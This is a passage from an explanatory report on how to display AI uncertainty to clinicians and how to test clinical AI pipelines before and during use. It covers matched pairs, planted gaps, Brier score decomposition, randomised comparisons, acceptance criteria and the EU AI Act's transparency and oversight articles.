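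Suppose a hospital's software applies the same rule to everyone but defers on 10% of patients in one group and 30% in another. Suppose also that, as in the clinicians' experiment, every 100 deferrals for patients who need treatment lead to 11 more missed treatments than working without AI. For every 100 patients who need treatment, the deferrals would then add about 1 missed treatment in the first group and about 3 in the second.

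Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag, which they consider easier to defend under equality law, but they accept that nobody can be sure it would improve decisions. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for caution. Seeing wrong predictions cut clinicians' accuracy from 62% to 50%, and a flag would have to prevent that drop. The experiment didn't test flagged predictions.

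### How far clinicians correct an AI's mistakes

Approval of a medical AI system often rests on the expectation that a doctor will notice when it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians a chance to notice such an error. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. In each, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones.

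The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Asked afterwards how effective it was on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the physicians did not realise this.

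Because of the label, physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of every 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of every 30 in the other group. Anyone who looked only at recoveries would think the AI was right. To find the mistake, they had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

A display could make that comparison for them by showing the recovery rate of treated patients under each label. The experiments didn't test this or any other display of uncertainty, and physicians saw only labels and outcomes. Real doctors have more information, which might make a false label easier to spot, but they rarely see outcomes so quickly.

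Evidence from real clinics supports the same conclusion. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a tool built on GPT-4o in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from July to September 2024 and found that the tool had made harmful recommendations in 115.

| What happened to the harmful recommendation | Records |
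|---|---|
| The clinician adopted it fully | 25 |
| The clinician adopted it partly | 42 |
| The clinician did not act on it | 48 |

So 67 of the 115, or 58%, appeared in the final documentation. The clinicians didn't accept everything, since the tool led to no changes in 62% of all the records. The reviewers also found 118 records in which the tool had reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations. The tool may have done more good than harm, but the counts don't account for how serious each risk was, and there were no comparison clinics.

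The Kenyan study did not test uncertainty displays, so it can't show whether a warning would have stopped any of the 67. A warning based on the model's confidence could have helped only if that confidence was lower for the harmful recommendations than for the sound ones.

### The objection that it slows or confuses people

Every extra figure takes time to read, and busy staff have little to spare. AI advice can slow them down even without extra figures. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on written cases by 6.5 percentage points but added about 119 seconds per case, or about an hour over 30 patients. Some of the added time may have gone into useful thought. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, requiring people to think before they see the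 AI's answer may reduce overreliance but takes more effort.

The evidence for the risk of confusion is stronger. Shading words raised agreement with wrong answers, showing scores for each step discouraged checking, and a deferral notice led to undertreatment. Each display gave people more information about uncertainty but had an effect its designers wouldn't want.

The best reply is to show uncertainty only where it could change the decision, so an interval would appear on the main screen only if it crossed the ward's treatment threshold. If a doctor sees 40 estimates in a shift and takes 20 seconds to consider each interval, considering them all takes about 13 minutes. If only six cross the threshold, that falls to two minutes. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops methods for learning when to disclose information, using data on how people classified noisy images with lists of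 different lengths.

Selective display also has drawbacks. The software needs the reader's threshold, and a reader may take a blank space to mean that the AI's output is certain. The screen should include a note on what a blank means and keep the full figures one click away for readers with other thresholds.

### Choosing a format

A team can choose a display in five steps.

1. Ask the people who will use the screen what they have to decide, at what probability they would act, and what they can do when in doubt. If uncertainty couldn't change any of their actions, keep it in the record and off the main screen.

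2. Match the format to what the person can do about the doubt.

| What the person has to do | What to show | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a risk with a cut-off | A number beside the cut-off: "Risk 15%, treat above 10%" | A single number hides how rough the estimate is |
| Decide whether to find out more | An interval and a next step: "Risk 6% to 18%; a blood count would narrow this" | None of the experiments above tested intervals |
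| Choose between several diagnoses | A short list, with freedom to choose something else | Long lists help little, and may help some groups less |
| Decide without the AI | "Not assessed. This is not a negative result." | Clinicians undertreated after a vaguer notice |
| Check a written claim | The source's own words, with a link | A link can raise trust even if nobody opens it |

3. Check on local cases that the AI's right answers usually have higher confidence than its wrong ones. If they don't, no format will make the figures useful.

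4. Try the simplest suitable format with the people who will use it, on cases with known answers, including plenty that the AI gets wrong. Assign people at random to work without AI, with the AI's answer alone, or with the answer and the uncertainty display. Reliably detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% takes about 300 decisions per group on patients who need treatment, and more if each person makes many of them.

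5. Count missed and needless actions separately, along with the time taken, for each group of patients and for staff with and without experience of AI. Keep the display if it improves those results by enough to justify the time, and drop it if it only changes how confident people feel.

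## Testing the whole pipeline before and during use

Even a good display can't show a doubt that an earlier step removed, so a team needs to test the whole pipeline, from the original evidence to the decision. The team can start with matched pairs and planted gaps, which at first need only written cases and the software. Scoring against outcomes takes months of records, and a randomised comparison needs time from many busy people, so these can come later.

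### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two evidence files that differ in only one respect, such as the strength, age or independence of the evidence, and that difference should change the decision.

| What differs | File A | File B | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | A clear scan with no bleeding visible | The same scan with the back of the skull blurred | A: give the drug. B: scan again |
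| Age | A picture of a barracks from last week | The same picture from seven years ago | A: continue the review. B: get a new picture |
| Independence | Two engineers separately report missile engines | One engineer is behind both reports | A: brief the minister. B: look for another source |

The tester runs both files through the pipeline. If the outputs are identical, no reader could tell the files apart, and the pipeline has failed on that pair. If they differ, the tester checks whether decision makers notice the difference and act on it.

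The test also needs pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the scanner's model number. Otherwise a pipeline that reacts to every change would pass. Software testers call this general approach metamorphic testing. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applied it to complete document workflows by changing only the file format, which should not alter the substance of the output. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models and warns that an edit can accidentally change a text's meaning.

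People should therefore check the pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to check pairs of sentences missed most of the pairs that people rejected. The pairs the models did flag tended to be hard for language models, so removing them would have made the test easier.

Language models can also answer differently when they receive the same file twice. If 12% of identical reruns give a different output, a change in 15% of matched pairs is weak evidence that the difference within each pair had an effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends this comparison with repeated runs and used it to measure how much rewording a request changed the verdicts of 25 AI judges.

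In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran matched tests on 13 language models. In one test, two sources disagreed and the researchers swapped the sources' track records. They also varied the quality of the evidence, whether the reports were independent, and when the events happened. The last four columns below show how many percentage points each change moved the model's choices.

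| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Track record | Quality | Independence | Time of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 7 | 27 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 9 | 55 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 9 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 44 |

All five models could identify the source with the better track record, but swapping the sources' track records changed every choice by GPT-6 Sol and none by Qwen3.8-27B. Asking a model whether it recognises good evidence is therefore a poor test of whether it uses that evidence. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have shown the difference either, because all five models were right at least 96% of the time when a trusted record settled the question.

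The disputed cases had no single right answer, so the study measured what influenced the models, not whether they judged well. A small measured effect also doesn't prove that a model always ignores a factor. For example, GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' track records so closely that their independence may have had little chance to affect its answers. Some models improved with better instructions. Telling two of the Qwen models how to weigh the evidence made them 39 and 47 points more sensitive to the sources' track records than giving them a structured list of the evidence did.

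No published study seems to have given matched pairs like these to people at the end of a complete pipeline. The test could show that a pipeline hides a particular difference from those people, but not how often that difference comes up in real work.

### An invented result with 100 pairs

Suppose 100 decision makers each judge one pair of files using the full evidence. They see the two files on different days, mixed in with other cases. A decision maker distinguishes the pair by making the right decision on both files, and 80 of the 100 do so. In a separate group of 100 who work from the pipeline's output, 35 do so, a loss of 45 percentage points.

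Standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.062

95% interval = 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.062 = 0.45 ± 0.12

The loss is therefore probably between 33 and 57 points. The pipeline group's 35% is also only 10 points above chance, since someone who tossed a coin for each file would get both right 25% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all 200 results are independent. If each group had ten people judging ten pairs each, one careless person could affect ten results. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval would widen to about plus or minus 20 points. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) allowed for such correlation when setting its target of 250 participants, assuming values of 0.1 to 0.4.

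The same 100 people could instead serve in both groups, each judging one pair with the full evidence and a different pair through the pipeline. Half should start with the pipeline, because practice with full evidence may teach people what to look for. The totals of 80 and 35 would then no longer be enough to calculate the interval. The tester would also need to know how many people succeeded only with the full evidence (b) and how many succeeded only with the pipeline (c):

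Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If b is 50 and c is 5, the interval is still about plus or minus 12 points. If everyone who succeeded with the pipeline also succeeded with the full evidence, then b is 45, c is 0, and the interval narrows to plus or minus 10 points.

Smaller losses need more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, with the usual 5% significance threshold, each separate group needs

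(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 people

Testing the same people under both conditions could cut the number needed to about 155 in total, if 15% of them succeed only with the full evidence and 5% only with the pipeline.

### Planted gaps and conflicts

For this test, the team agrees how the output should show a particular gap or contradiction, then creates it by removing something from a file or adding conflicting information. For example, the output should list a missing blood count as outstanding, and if two notes conflict about an allergy, it should show both.

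*One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Its examples suggest what to plant. In one recording, the patient's first name was inaudible, and the software made one up and used it throughout. Another note listed examination findings from a telephone call in which nobody had examined the patient. A third left out the working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient.

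Missing information should lower confidence only if it matters, so the test should also remove irrelevant facts. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) tested software that judges whether a patient suits a clinical trial and gives a confidence score. For each case, the researchers had GPT-5.4 produce one copy without a critical fact and another without an irrelevant one. Confidence fell much more when the critical fact was missing.

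*MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time, such as laboratory tests or symptoms, and found that models' diagnoses became less accurate. This shows that the hidden information mattered. A doctor also needs to know whether the software reports missing information, so a team should score that separately.

The files should contain only what people knew at the time. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), four language models diagnosed patients correctly 14.2 percentage points more often from the summaries used in such tests than from records of what was known when the patient arrived. That gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

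The files should also be as long and untidy as real ones. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test using records from obstetrics and gynaecology, the best score was 79.1% when models received only the relevant evidence and 68.7% when they received full patient histories.

Planted cases test only for failures that somebody thought of. They may also make reviewers seem more careful than they usually are, because people who keep finding errors start to expect them.

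### Scoring calibration and resolution against outcomes

Once real outcomes are available, the team can score the probabilities at each handoff, including the deciders' own estimates. The Brier score splits into the parts it needs. Put all cases with the same stated probability into one group. For group k, let n be the number of cases, p the stated probability and o the share that turned out true. Let ō be the share that turned out true among all N cases. Then

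Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration error, the second is the resolution, and the last term depends only on how common the event is. For example, suppose the software exaggerates the probabilities for the 1,000 cases from the start, reporting 99% for the half with a 90% chance of being true and 70% for the half with a 60% chance. The decision makers learn from experience to distrust the software and end up putting every case at 75%.

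| Where the probability comes from | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence (90% and 60%) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |
| The software's output (99% and 70%) | 0.009 | 0.0225 | 0.174 |
| The deciders (75% for all) | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Most of the loss happens between the screen and the decider, where a test of the software alone would miss it.

Small groups make resolution look better than it is. If every case had a 75% chance of being true and the team sorted 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20, luck alone would produce an apparent resolution of about 0.009. With two groups of 500, it would be about 0.0002, so a few large groups are safer than many small ones.

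Some measures with "calibration" in their names reward overconfidence. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial with physicians that included an exploratory measure called confidence calibration error. This was the average gap between a physician's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which was 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A physician who is right 70% of the time and honestly reports 70% confidence every time gets an average gap of 0.42. If the same physician claimed 100% confidence every time, the gap would fall to 0.30, a better score. The Brier score, where lower is also better, correctly favours the honest reports, giving them 0.21 and the overconfident ones 0.30.

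Outcomes can be uncertain too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinic visits with and without an AI tool. Physicians judged the quality of care, and pairs of them agreed on 69% of diagnoses and 67% of treatments. When agreement is that low, a team should have several people judge each case, and prefer outcomes such as laboratory results where they exist.

Other studies have scored a model against outcomes, or people against known answers. No published study seems to have measured both calibration and resolution at every step of a working pipeline, including the decision maker. Even such a study couldn't show whether people made better decisions with the pipeline than they would have without it.

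### Comparing three groups of people

A randomised comparison can answer that question. One group gets the full evidence, another gets the processed evidence, and a third gets the processed evidence with access to the sources. All three should have the same limited time they would have at work, since the main reason to process evidence is that people are busy.

If the group with only processed evidence does worse than the group with everything, the information the pipeline removed would have helped more than its convenience did. If access to sources eliminates the difference, the team can keep the summary and make the sources easy to open. The comparison can't show which step caused a loss, so the team still needs matched pairs to identify that step.

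Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, used a design close to this one. They asked 162 members of the public to check AI answers about three conservation articles, and about 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. The rates below for wrong and right answers are calculated from the study's published averages.

| What people could see | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per correct judgement |
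|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 74% | 91% | 86% | 46 |
| Three passages found by a search tool | 81% | 84% | 83% | 33 |
| Another AI's explanation | 40% | 98% | 81% | 25 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, yet people with the AI explanation failed to catch most of the wrong answers. They scored well because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of them. The researchers had told the AI that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. No group had both the explanation and the article, so the study can't show whether having the article as well would have helped.

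*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the passages it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in some cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the passages supported the AI kept their right answer in 23 of 25 such cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept it in only 8 of 23.

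These numbers are small, and some physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because they already doubted their own answer. Every physician saw the passages, so the study can't show how the physicians would have done without them. The results are still a good reason to test whether access to sources helps, since a passage on the right topic can seem to support a wrong answer.

No published trial seems to have compared all three groups. The rare-disease trial randomly assigned physicians to use either the internet alone or the internet with an AI tool, which covers part of the design.

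The team should measure what people decide, because people may not know what influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as people ranked them as the stronger influence. The team should also measure how long reviewing takes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI drafts, but reviewing took as long as before because they still had to check everything.

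### Rating outputs as decision material

A cheaper check is to have people rate the pipeline's outputs without running a trial. In a framework published in 2026, Nias, Aryal and colleagues, in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, treat each output as material that somebody might act on. Reviewers give it a score from 1 to 5 on six questions:

- Does it communicate uncertainty and limits?
- Is it plausible?
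- Does it help the reader understand?
- Does it show its sources and assumptions?
- Can somebody act on it?
- Does it invite further questions?

The framework keeps these scores separate because an average could hide a serious weakness. The researchers tried it on 240 outputs, and the tasks included deciding whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage it. About 35 of the outputs (14.6%) scored high for plausibility, clarity and usefulness but low for showing what they were based on, and a busy commander might well act on one of these.

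The reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. They agreed least on whether an output communicated uncertainty. They also judged the impression an output would give, without looking for specific factual errors, so a made-up caveat could score as well as a real one. The ratings are useful for choosing which outputs to compare with the evidence, but they are too unreliable to use for deciding whether a product passes.

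### Monitoring the pipeline in use

A pipeline that passes its tests can fail later, even if nobody changes its software, because its inputs can change. Suppose the radiology department adopts a new form with a separate box for image quality, and the summariser doesn't read that box. The doctor would then not be told when a scan was blurred. Patient outcomes might take months to reveal this, but testing with a matched pair written on the new form would reveal it the same day.

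A team should therefore keep a set of matched pairs and rerun it on a schedule and whenever someone changes a model, a prompt or a form. It should withhold some pairs from the supplier so that nobody can tune the product to pass them. The team also needs to know when the model changes. Chanda and colleagues used a model that a clinic can run on its own computers, partly because the clinic can then keep the same version. If a hospital uses a model over the internet, its contract should at least require notice of changes to the model.

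Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning than monitoring outcomes. A jump in missing blood counts, a new type of document or a sudden fall in the number of tentative statements may mean that the pipeline's original tests no longer apply.

Rare events are harder to monitor. If software gives 500 patients a 1% risk of a complication, about five should have one, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to ten. If the real risk were 2%, the count would still fall in that range more than half the time. The team can combine records from several hospitals, and it can count events that usually come before the harm, such as critical remarks missing from summaries. It can also add planted cases to routine work, provided staff have agreed and no planted case could lead someone to treat a real patient.

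Some outcomes become visible only when someone acts. Suppose software flags 200 of 1,000 patients for a biopsy, and 60 of them have cancer. If nobody tests the other 800, the software will seem to have found every cancer. Testing a random 100 of the 800 might find two cancers, which suggests about 16 among all 800. The software would then have found about 79% of the cancers (60 of 76). With only two cases in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 97%. Elusion sampling checks discarded documents in the same way. Where a biopsy would be too risky, the hospital can follow unflagged patients' later records instead.

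Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted event. If 100 patients each have a 50% risk of sepsis without early treatment, and treatment halves that risk, about 25 will develop sepsis. The software will then seem to overestimate the risk, and someone who "corrected" its 50% to 25% might switch off the alerts that were preventing the other 25 cases. To avoid this, the hospital can first run the software without showing staff its predictions, then record who received treatment and when once staff start using it. Intelligence agencies have the same problem when a warning leads a government to prevent an attack.

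### Proposed acceptance criteria

A team should set its criteria before seeing any results, because people can justify accepting almost any result afterwards. These limits suit decisions where a mistake could kill someone, and a team with less at stake could reasonably loosen them.

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| On matched pairs, deciders lose less than 10 points compared with full evidence, and the whole 95% interval is below 10 | A small test can fail to find a large loss |
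| Irrelevant changes alter the output no more often than rerunning the same file does | A pipeline that reacts to everything would otherwise pass |
| All of at least 60 dangerous planted gaps appear on the decider's main screen | One hidden gap can kill, and 60 successes only show that the failure rate is probably below 5% |
| The output keeps at least 90% of the resolution in its inputs, on the same cases | Relabelling can fix calibration later, but it can't restore lost resolution |
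| When the output is wrong, deciders do no worse than people without it | Average accuracy can rise while people miss more of the errors |
| The main results hold for each large group of patients or type of case | Good results for most cases can hide a failure in the rest |
| Checking fits into the time staff have | People will skip a check that takes too long |
| The team repeats the matched pairs and planted gaps before any changed model goes live | The earlier results apply to the earlier version |

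Testing against the 10-point limit requires many participants. If the pipeline causes no loss and 80% of deciders distinguish the pairs, a test with 250 people per group has an 80% chance of passing. If the true loss is 5 points, the test needs about 1,100 people per group for the same chance. A small clinic can't run a study of that size, so hospitals could share one, or a regulator could require the supplier to pay for it.

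The criterion for wrong outputs may be the hardest to meet. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would have failed it, because the AI's wrong predictions made their decisions less accurate. A product can fail this criterion and still do more good than harm overall. A hospital that accepts such a product for that reason should record its decision and reasoning.

### What the EU AI Act requires

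The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and emergency patient triage, and many AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help companies work out whether their systems are high-risk. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like Maven.

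According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy the supplier tested and expects, how the supplier measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people.

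Article 14 is about human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these dates.

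| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

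Neither article explicitly requires a system to preserve uncertainty. A supplier could publish an accurate overall figure for a product that gives every case the same 75%, or that drops the radiologist's remark about the blur. A regulator might argue that such a product breaches the general duty in Article 13 because nobody can interpret its output correctly. This reading is reasonable, but the text doesn't settle it, and suppliers will probably do no more than the standards and guidelines specify.

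*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways for regulators to check compliance. A checklist can confirm that staff had training on automation bias and that there is a stop button. An experiment can measure whether staff notice wrong outputs and override them, but it costs much more and its results may not apply elsewhere. The paper suggests adding experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For software that summarises evidence, a checklist can't establish whether readers would notice that a summary had left out a doubt, so a regulator should at least ask for the results of tests with planted gaps and matched pairs.
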